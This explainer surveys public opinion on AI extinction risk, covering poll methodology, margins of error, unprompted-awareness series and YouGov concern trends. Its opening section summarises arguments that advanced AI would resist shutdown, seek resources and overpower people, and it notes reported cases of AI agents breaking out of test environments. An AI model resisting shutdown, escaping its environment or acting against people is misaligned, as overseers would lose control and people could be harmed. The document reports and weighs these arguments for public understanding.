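# Public Opinion on AI Extinction Risk: How Exposure, Reflection and Other People's Views Change Belief

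## What it means to have considered, believed or worried about AI extinction

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. For decades the idea was discussed mainly by a small group of philosophers, programmers and science-fiction writers. Since 2023, newspapers, pollsters and the heads of AI companies have presented it to the general public. Most of the research on public responses comes from the United States and Britain, and several of the organisations that produce it also campaign on AI risk. Their polls can seem to contradict one another, often because they measure different things under the same name.

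### The claim and the argument over it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that does research and advocacy, published the best-known version of the claim, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and does not explain how it would happen.

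Extinction is narrower than existential risk, which also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control or potential. People switch between the two meanings. AI researchers use the shorthand p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The estimates in that article range from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Hinton estimates 10 to 20%, but calls all such numbers wild guesses.

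The main argument for the claim has about four steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, sets them out at length in *The Problem*.

1. AI progress has no reason to stop at human ability, since computers already outpace brains in speed and memory and developers can add more hardware.
2. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to keep steering towards a result whatever gets in the way, as a chess program does, whether or not it has anything like human desires.
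3. Developers train these systems rather than design them line by line, and have no dependable method for giving them the goals they intend.
4. For almost any goal, being shut down is an obstacle and extra resources are a help, so a system far more capable than people would come into conflict with them and win.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which comes from outside the campaign, supports the third step by concluding that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the systems will pursue goals fatal to everyone.

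Sceptics mostly attack the last step, arguing that killing every human is extraordinarily hard and that nobody has shown how an AI would do it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed to wipe out. He and two colleagues examined only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he reports that launching all of the world's 12,000-odd nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. So would a germ that killed 99.99% of those it infected, since more than 800,000 people would remain and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. The team found two routes it could not exclude: a combination of engineered pathogens, and the secret manufacture of a few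 hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases. Either would require an AI that aimed at extinction, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help it and hide its actions, and could keep itself running after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be "very hard", though not impossible. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says more bluntly that he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how motive and superintelligence would lead to complete annihilation.

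Other sceptics reject an earlier step in the argument for extinction risk. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the car. LeCun blames bad engineering for the recent cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

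Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Vermeer's team examined threats that people already know about. MIRI would reply that developers cannot predict the strategies of something much cleverer than they are, so a list of known weapons settles little. People who hear both sides have no experiment to check them against, which is one reason to expect that the messenger and other people's reactions will influence what they believe.

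### Five things a poll can measure

Imagine a respondent called Maureen, who drives a school bus in Ohio. Five pollsters ring her in the same week.

| What the poll measures | The question | Maureen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of the claim | Have you heard people say that AI could wipe out humanity? | Yes, many times |
| Having thought about it | How much time have you spent thinking it through? | Ten minutes, after a podcast |
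| Judging it likely | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Being worried | How worried are you about it? | Somewhat worried |
| Ranking it as a priority | Which issues matter most to your vote? | Prices, then health care; AI does not make her top ten |

These answers are consistent with one another. Three per cent of eight billion people is 240 million expected deaths, so a person may think extinction improbable and still worry about it. Maureen's brother might put the chance at 40% and not worry, because he feels he can do nothing about it. A newspaper could accurately count Maureen either among the Americans who fear AI extinction or among those who dismiss it.

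The first row does not separate recognition from unprompted awareness. Maureen recognises the claim when a pollster describes it, but if someone asked her to name things that could end the human race, she would say nuclear war and perhaps an asteroid. Unprompted awareness would require her to name AI herself, which is a much stricter test than recognition. Her 3% is a prompted belief, because she had no number in mind until the pollster asked for one. Her ranking of issues reflects salience, meaning how high a subject stands among the things a person cares about or votes on.

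Some questionnaires ask about likelihood and severity separately. In an older American survey, respondents judged how likely a global risk was within ten years and, separately, how bad it would be. The *Topline questionnaire* gives 573 people's answers about "harmful consequences" of AI. About 28% put the likelihood above 60%, while 35% expected the impact to be severe or catastrophic if the harm occurred. A single question about whether AI is "a serious threat" would have combined the two judgments. Roughly one in ten did not know how likely the harm was, and about one in seven did not know how bad it would be; a poll without a "don't know" option pushes such people to give an opinion. The harm in that question was also far less severe than extinction, which a reader who saw only the percentages could easily miss.

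### How to read the numbers

A survey uses the answers of perhaps a thousand people to estimate what millions think. How those people are chosen matters most. For a probability sample, researchers draw addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so they know each person's chance of being selected. An opt-in panel is made up of people who volunteered to take surveys, often for small rewards, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included. Opt-in panels are cheap, fast and common in research on attitudes toward AI.

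Researchers have partly measured how much less accurate opt-in samples are than probability panels. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a study from the summer of 2021, in which the non-partisan American polling organisation gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all. Pew then compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, such as government statistics. The probability panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. No official statistic records how many people fear extinction, so the error on that question could be smaller or larger than either figure.

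Both kinds of survey rely on weighting, which makes the sample resemble the population on traits such as age, sex and education. If graduates make up 40% of a sample but 35% of adults, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.875 of a person and each non-graduate as slightly more than one. The effect is often small. In the American questionnaire above, 21.8% of respondents said that harm from AI would be severe, and weighting changed this to 20.5%. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that the pollster has not measured. If people who volunteer for online surveys are keener on technology than their neighbours of the same age and schooling, weighting on those traits will not remove the difference.

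The margin of error describes the luck of the draw: how far a random sample's result is likely to fall from the answer the whole population would give. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people asked, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. Suppose half of 1,000 people say they are worried. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25; dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025; the square root is 0.0158; and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The true figure probably lies between 47% and 53%. In about five such polls out of a hundred it will lie outside the range. Subgroups are shakier: AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, gives 6.9 points for a group of 200. Weighting tends to widen the margin further.

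The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so it does not strictly apply to opt-in polls, although many report a margin anyway. Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* explains that such a figure must rely on modelling assumptions about what other samples from the same source would have looked like. A margin of error also does not account for errors caused by bad question wording.

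Trends are easy to get wrong because answers depend on how a question is worded. The safest evidence that opinion has changed comes from putting the same question, with the same answer options, to the same kind of sample at two dates. Even then, both samples have a margin of error. With 1,000 people in each of two random samples, a change has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing different questions is much riskier. If 60% are "concerned" about extinction in a spring poll and 20% call it "likely" in an autumn one, opinion need not have changed, since someone like Maureen, who is concerned about extinction but doesn't think it likely, would give the same answers in both seasons. Long-running questions on AI are scarce, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out, and most surveys capture opinion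 at only one point in time.

### How the claim reached the public

The idea of AI extinction is older than computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, begins in 1863. Public attention to the idea is much more recent.

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the institute that later becomes MIRI. Its first aim is to build safe advanced AI, according to the scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, and much of the debate takes place in online communities.
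- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. The *Timeline of AI safety* marks this as the year the subject began to get more mainstream attention.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and millions of people try a capable chatbot for the first time.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
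- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety releases its one-sentence statement. Hinton has by then left Google to speak more freely about the dangers.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior colleagues who stayed backed parts of it.

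Campaigners intended much of this publicity. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the LessWrong forum post announcing the 2023 sentence, expressed the hope of moving the risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas considered respectable in public debate. The preamble to the sentence, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), gave as a reason that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

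Critics see the same events as a manufactured scare. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt traces both open letters to a handful of wealthy donors. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry set the terms of the debate. Funding and motive don't affect whether the claim is true, but they matter to anyone studying public belief, because a person who has heard an idea mainly from its advocates may answer differently after hearing from its opponents.

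### From hearing to acting

Engagement with AI extinction risk can range from seeing a headline to writing to a senator, and a person can stop at any point along the way. Many people only hear about the risk. Some then encounter the argument for it briefly, in an article, a video or a talk. Researchers can test the effect of this brief exposure well by showing the material to a random half of their participants and comparing the two groups' answers, though participants who guess what the researcher wants may give that answer.

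The effects of longer thought, over hours or weeks, are harder to study. People who choose to spend a month reading about AI extinction were probably more worried than average to begin with, so their worry afterwards is weak evidence of the reading's effect. Other people also influence belief at every stage, whether through the views of a trusted scientist, a party leader or a relative, or through the impression that everyone else has started to take the risk seriously. Someone can adopt the belief this way without having thought about it for even ten minutes.

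Action, such as voting, donating or calling a representative's office, comes last, if at all. It competes with everything else a person cares about. After a long evening considering the arguments, Maureen might raise her estimate of the risk from 3% to 10% and still vote based on the price of groceries.

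## How many people name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted

Pollsters measure unprompted awareness by asking an open question about what might cause human extinction and counting the people who write in AI. Respondents can name only dangers that have occurred to them. If a closed question asks how likely AI is to cause extinction, someone who has never connected the two can still tick "somewhat likely", and the pollster can't distinguish that answer from one formed over years.

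Even the same people's answers depend on how they are asked. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people. Its *Paper Summary* reports that respondents put the chance of AI causing extinction within a century at 13.5% on average. Elsey and Moss's *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) cites the Observatory's figures for those who named AI unprompted as about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch. Closed questions about worry give much higher numbers, such as the 73% of Americans who were concerned about a threat to human survival in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

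### The American series

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans five times to "list three events, in order of probability (from most to least probable)", that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who lists AI or a similar term as aware. "Robots" and "computers" qualify, but "technology" does not. The count may well leave out people who meant AI when they wrote "technology", and it may include people who wrote "computers" but were thinking of a hacked power grid.

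Participants are adults living in the United States who speak fluent English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the sample as 300, but its *AI X-risk in the News* reports 350 people in the April 2023 round, in seven groups of 50. The first two rounds were part of an experiment on media coverage, and the series uses only the answers people gave before they read or watched anything.

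| Survey | Share naming AI | Margin of error (points) | Points gained per month since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.4 | 1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 0.45 |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 1.25 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published shares, assuming 300 people in every round except April 2023. The 24% comes from Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk). The 34% comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which was online by late August 2026.

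Otto calls this method rough because some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. He therefore does not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. He has more confidence in the upward trend, and describes awareness as "robustly rising".

### Is the rise more than chance?

The margin of error for the 24% result is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300), or about 4.8 percentage points. If the 300 respondents were a random sample, the share of Americans who would have named AI in December 2025 was probably between 19% and 29%.

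A comparison of two surveys has to allow for bad luck in both of them:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For the rise from 15% to 24%, the first term under the root is 0.15 × 0.85 / 300 = 0.000425, and the second is 0.24 × 0.76 / 300 = 0.000608. They add up to 0.001033, the square root is 0.032, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.063, or 6.3 points. The rise of 9 points is larger than that. If nothing had changed, a gap this wide would appear in about one pair of surveys in 200. The next rise, from 24% to 34%, also exceeds its margin (10 points against 7.2). The increase between April 2023 and April 2024 was only 3 points, against a margin of 5.3, so awareness may not have changed that year.

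The Existential Risk Observatory included the phrase "the curve is steepening" in the title of its August post, but it treats this as more speculative than the rise itself. It suggests that the recent pace may match that of the months after ChatGPT's launch, and in the table both periods show a gain of 1.25 points a month. The evidence for steepening is weaker. A straight line from 15% in April 2024 to 34% in August 2026 passes through about 28.6% in December 2025, just inside the margin of error around the 24% that the Observatory measured. Growth could therefore have been steady if that one sample happened to include too few people who would name AI. The monthly gain rose by an estimated 0.8 points after December 2025, with a margin of error of 1.1. Five surveys are also too few to distinguish contagion from an ordinary response to the news.

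These calculations assume random selection, but Prolific's participants volunteered. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's users are "quite liberal and quite educated", with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and said researchers should weight the answers. The complaint is fair, but these two traits probably do not inflate the numbers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an American survey by the British polling company, Republicans were if anything more likely than Democrats to choose AI as a cause of extinction (18% to 12%). Elsey and Moss found little or no link with education in Britain. A more serious worry is that volunteers may be keener on technology, which weighting would not correct. That would distort the percentage in every round. It would also distort the trend if Prolific users' interest in AI grew more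 than other Americans' did between 2022 and 2026, which nobody has measured.

The Observatory's explanations of the rise are guesses, since the surveys do not ask people where they got the idea. It attributed the first increase to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of participants knew of by April 2023. (Its write-up gives this increase as "178 percent", but going from 6.9% to 12.3% is a 78% increase.) The August post tentatively attributes the 2026 increase to faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", a run of heavily reported incidents in which AI agents misbehaved.

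### The same task in Britain, and with a list

Jamie Elsey and David Moss work at Rethink Priorities, an American think tank that does polling for non-profits. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. They too recruited on Prolific, but they weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote in that summer's general election. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories and checked its work by hand. As in the American series, they counted "robots" as AI but not general references to technology.

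An estimated 9% of British adults in mid-2024 would name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%. AI was about level with natural disasters, which were at 10%. The margin of error on the 9% is roughly 1.5 points, so the British figure is below the 15% that the Observatory found in America in April 2024. Nationality, weighting or slightly different wording may explain the gap.

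YouGov instead asks respondents to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list that includes "robots / artificial intelligence". YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5% of Britons chose AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. In the American version in August 2025, 16% of the 1,128 respondents chose AI, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

| Survey | Format | AI | Nuclear | Climate change |
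|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | Open, three answers | 9% | 42% | 58% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | List, up to three | 17% | 55% | 38% |
| Otto, United States, December 2025 | Open, three answers | 24% | not given | not given |
| YouGov, United States, August 2025 | List, up to three | 16% | 55% | 34% |

In Britain, the share of people who chose AI from YouGov's list was nearly twice the share who named it in the open survey, even though YouGov's respondents mostly chose two items and almost everyone in the open survey gave three. Climate change had a much lower share on the list than in the open survey. Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations for AI's higher share on the list, and call both speculative. People may never think of AI extinction by themselves but find it plausible once they see it written down. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly,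 and feel able to say it only when a pollster presents it as a normal answer. Timing might also have contributed, because YouGov published its 17% figure more than a year before the open survey, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement was widely covered in the news.

In the American surveys, by contrast, fewer people chose AI from a list than named it unaided. This is probably partly because respondents gave different numbers of answers. The percentages in YouGov's American survey add up to 208, or about 2.3 choices for each person who gave an answer, so AI received around 7.7% of all choices. If each of the Observatory's 300 participants listed three causes, AI received 8% of those. Counted this way, the two surveys nearly agree, and including AI in a list did not visibly raise its share. A list does collect some answers that few people would have volunteered. In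 YouGov's survey, 3% of American adults chose a zombie apocalypse, though presumably not all of them were serious.

Far fewer people choose AI when they can pick only one cause. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. That same month, 12% of the Observatory's participants put AI in their top three.

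### What it means to leave AI out

Readers of Otto's post on the LessWrong forum objected that the method would count people as unaware of AI risk when they may know that some experts fear extinction from AI but consider three other dangers more likely. A related objection was that a place in the top three is weak evidence of how likely a person thinks the event is. Otto accepted both points but doubted that they affect the results much. He argued that most people find extinction almost absurd, and that hardly anyone has three other serious extinction worries that could keep AI off their list.

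The British data count against his reply. Of the 1,452 people whom Elsey and Moss surveyed, 1,302 named exactly three kinds of danger, usually war, the environment and disease. People may not worry deeply about these, but naming them fills the answer spaces and may leave no room for AI. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party whose manifesto did not raise concerns about AI, tended to be the most likely to name it. Elsey and Moss suggest that Reform voters seldom name climate change and so have a space left over. Similarly, only 12% of Republicans in YouGov's American survey chose climate change, against 56% of Democrats. The difference between the parties on AI is small enough to be chance, so this is only a hint. But if other dangers do crowd out AI, the open question undercounts the people who know the claim.

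News can also change what comes to mind. In January 2022, 43% of Britons put nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% did, according to YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries*, while the figures for other causes hardly changed. Some of the people who wrote "AI" in August 2026 had presumably seen a headline about it that week, and the share who name AI could fall again if the headlines stop.

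People who name AI as an extinction risk do not necessarily expect it to cause extinction. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies in the United States and China, found that the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. Someone with that view could rank AI third among the possible causes and give it a 1% chance of causing extinction. In Britain, the share choosing AI rose by 10 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, but the share expecting an extinction event in their lifetimes stayed at around one in ten.

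The Observatory also asks for a percentage, which should measure likelihood more directly. Otto trusts it less, because many participants "just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they did not see AI as an existential risk. The trends in the two measures were usually similar. Another LessWrong reader was more optimistic about the same data, concluding that the job of raising awareness is "just about accomplished" if a quarter of Americans put AI in their top three.

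### How much people have heard or thought

Pollsters could settle the matter by asking people whether they have heard that AI could cause human extinction and how long they have spent thinking about it. They usually ask only whether people have heard about AI in general. Direct research on attitudes to superhuman AI is also recent. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, described its survey as, to its knowledge, the first large public one on the subject in the United States.

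Nearly everyone in the United Kingdom and the United States has heard of AI. DSIT, the British government's department for science and technology, found in its 2025/26 survey that 97% of UK adults were at least aware of it. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 76% of a probability panel of 1,320 adults, surveyed in June and July, had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. Only 5% had heard nothing at all, rising to 19% among people who had not used AI in the past month. Awareness was lower across the 25 countries surveyed by Pew Research Center (2025), where a median of 34% had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing.

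The Annenberg figure barely changed between spring and summer 2026, from 78% to 76%, while the Observatory's awareness figure rose 10 points between December 2025 and August 2026. The surveys differ too much for a firm conclusion, but together they suggest that Americans were not hearing more about AI overall, though they may have been hearing different things about it.

Pollsters have also asked the reverse question, what AI brings to mind. In 2023, the first thoughts of 17% of Britons were apocalyptic, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) includes a narrower question about which type of technology people think of first. Robots and science fiction were named by 8%, slightly more than named images and videos. Thinking of a film robot is very different from having considered whether AI could cause human extinction, but the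 Existential Risk Observatory's coding rule cannot distinguish the two. A commenter on the Observatory's first study assumed that most people know the idea from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and dismiss it as science fiction.

It is even harder to find survey data on how much time people have spent thinking about extinction risk from AI. The closest measure in YouGov's American survey is how well people believe they understand the issues around AI, and 14% said "a great deal" and another 41% "a fair amount". This measures confidence about all AI issues, from homework to unemployment, so someone could score highly without having thought about extinction.

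### Have most people simply not heard the argument?

Gabriel Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most ordinary people and policymakers have not heard of extinction risk, or of the superhuman AI that might cause it. Alfour started the lobbying programme of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules against superintelligence. He thinks other AI policy organisations misread the problem as one of persuasion, and so worry too much about looking respectable. He says campaigners first have to get people's attention and then inform them.

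Two months before Alfour wrote this, 76% of the Observatory's participants left AI off their lists. He could cite that in his support, but it falls well short of proof. The 24% who named AI must have met the idea in some form, and only about one American in twenty has heard nothing about AI, so the share who have met the idea could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly everyone. For Alfour to be right about the bare idea, that share would have to be below half. Half a century of films about murderous machines makes the lower end of the range hard to believe.

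His claim is much more plausible if it is about the argument. People can write "robots" on a questionnaire without knowing why an AI might resist being switched off, or why developers cannot reliably give it the goals they intend. Those who could explain these steps must be fewer than those who name AI, and even in August 2026 two thirds of the Observatory's participants did not name it. An inexpensive survey could test this directly by asking people whether they have heard the claim, then asking those who say yes to explain how AI would cause extinction.

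Unlike Alfour, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that psychological barriers limit people's engagement with stories of extinction. If so, telling more people about the risk would achieve less than he expects. Open-ended surveys cannot show which account is right, because neither people who have never heard the claim nor people who heard it and pushed it away would name AI.

Alfour's own evidence comes from the British parliament. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them came to support its campaign, which is explicit about extinction and superintelligence. Experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to such arguments, and he has a good case that they were wrong. The results are weaker evidence that lawmakers had been unaware of the risk. Those who agree to a meeting about AI are likely to be more open to the subject than those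 who ignore the email, and the count does not show how many of the 112 already knew the argument when ControlAI first wrote to them.

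## What people answer when asked directly, and why the numbers differ

Far more people express alarm about AI when a pollster mentions it than name it unprompted, and how many more depends on the question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 44% thought this likely. In the same month, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that only 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The 4% who picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction came from the same survey. Pollsters collected all these figures in less than two weeks, so people changing their minds can explain hardly any of the difference.

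### Three years of one question

YouGov probably has the longest-running poll that asks directly about extinction risk from AI. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI could bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Respondents can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure.

| Survey | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
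|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| YouGov, March 2024 | not given | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| YouGov, late 2024 | 1,110 | not given | not given | 36% |
| YouGov, 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | about 23% | 37% |
| YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
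| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and its low point, in a survey that MarketingProfs, an American trade publication, dates to 27 November–3 December 2024. In random samples of these sizes, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about three points. The recovery is less certain. Concern rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, but YouGov gives each survey a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin for the change is therefore about 5.7 points (√(4² + 4²)), which the rise only just exceeds. The later rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance.

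By spring 2026, Americans were about as concerned as they had been three years earlier. The share who were not sure had grown from 13% to 18%, but among those with an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in spring 2026. Unprompted awareness, however, doubled from 12% in April 2023 to 24% in December 2025. One possible explanation is that most of the people who now name AI unprompted would have said they were concerned in 2023 if a pollster had asked. This is a guess, because neither series followed the same people over time.

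National concern probably rose above its 2023 level of 46% later in 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published that September, reports concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, almost unchanged. Unless moderates had become much less concerned, the national figure must have been higher than in 2023.

### Did the earlier questions push people towards concern?

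Social media users complained about what respondents to the first YouGov poll had read just before answering the extinction question. That question came third, after one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and one about a six-month pause in AI development. The pause question quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov responded with a second poll within days. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause and how much that worried people, then listed AI with eight other threats, including asteroids and an alien invasion. The 10% who thought it impossible for AI to end the human race skipped the question about concern. The total was again 46%.

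This is reassuring, but it does not prove that question order makes no difference, because YouGov made several changes at once and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the phrase "profound risks" probably made people a little calmer, while asking several questions about the end of humanity could have made them more worried. To isolate the effect of order, YouGov would have had to give the two versions to random halves of the same sample.

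The questions asked before the extinction question changed again in later surveys in the series. YouGov (2024) asked early in its March questionnaire about the effects of AI, smartphones and the internet on society. In the spring 2026 survey, the extinction question was the last of 30 that YouGov published. By then respondents had considered up to ten possible harms from AI, such as deepfakes and the creation of weapons, and had said whether they would trust it with decisions about deadly force. If that list raised concern by even three or four points, the recovery since 2024 would look weaker. The surveys also sampled slightly different populations, some all adults and others only adult citizens.

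How a question names the threat could also affect the answers. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should logically be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI a month later. The gap is small enough to be chance, but YouGov's second 2023 poll has a larger one of the same kind. Early in that poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, though anyone concerned about that should logically also be concerned about the human race ending. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause evidently gave many people a reason for concern that they had not thought of minutes earlier.

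### Concern can mean several things

Elsey and Moss point out that someone who says "very concerned" about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. So in their survey of 14 April 2023, they asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI and, separately, how likely AI was to cause extinction.

An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. These answers covered every negative effect of AI, so the number who worried daily about extinction must have been smaller. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was also more strongly linked to worry than expecting extinction was. Elsey and Moss suggest that losing a job is easier to picture than human extinction, and that people may feel more able to do something about job loss.

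YouGov's poll on nine threats shows that people's concern about a threat can differ widely from how likely they think it is. Sixty-two percent of Americans thought an "act of God" was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers presumably expect the end of the world without dreading it. For AI, however, the figures were close, with 46% concerned and 44% who thought it likely. The ambiguity of "concern" therefore cannot explain why Elsey and Moss found much lower numbers for likelihood.

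### Likely by when, and how likely?

YouGov's question about likelihood had no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the year 2040 or the year 20,000. Elsey and Moss asked their respondents about both the next 10 years and the next 50, using the same answer scale. The longer period alone raised the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely from 9% to 22%.

YouGov's figures suggest that many people were thinking of the distant future. Only 18% of respondents thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end within a decade from any cause, compared with 51% within a thousand years. Since 44% thought extinction from AI likely, if people answered consistently, at least 26% of all respondents must have had a date more than a decade away in mind. Answers about nuclear weapons show that people are not always consistent, so 26% is only a rough guide.

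The answer scales differed too. Someone who thinks there is a small but real chance of extinction could choose "slightly likely", an answer that Elsey and Moss's survey offered but did not count as a yes. The mildest answer that YouGov counted as a yes was "somewhat likely", which the same person might choose. The surveys also used different opt-in panels, and Elsey and Moss used a statistical model to adjust their results to match the makeup of the adult population. The published results do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from each difference.

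Some people may also hide their views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. Elsey and Moss tried to detect this by asking respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, somewhat above the 9% who actually did. Respondents might have been attributing to others a belief they did not want to admit. They might equally have overestimated how worried others were, or struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question. Elsey and Moss could not tell which explanation was right.

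### "Threat", "destroy" and "extinct"

The mildest wording produces the largest figures. *Poll* (2023), a short report by the American radio station WIOD on another YouGov survey, reports that in August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could agree, because they only have to accept that a danger might arise at some point. Quinnipiac University Poll also asked about a threat to human survival in September 2026, and 73% were concerned.

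Fewer people agree with stronger claims. In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo News/YouGov poll thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. About eight months later, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Belief is unlikely to have halved in that time, since the share of people expressing concern in YouGov's polling was 43% before the period and 45% during it. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to include a collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors. Registered voters may also differ from the general public, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

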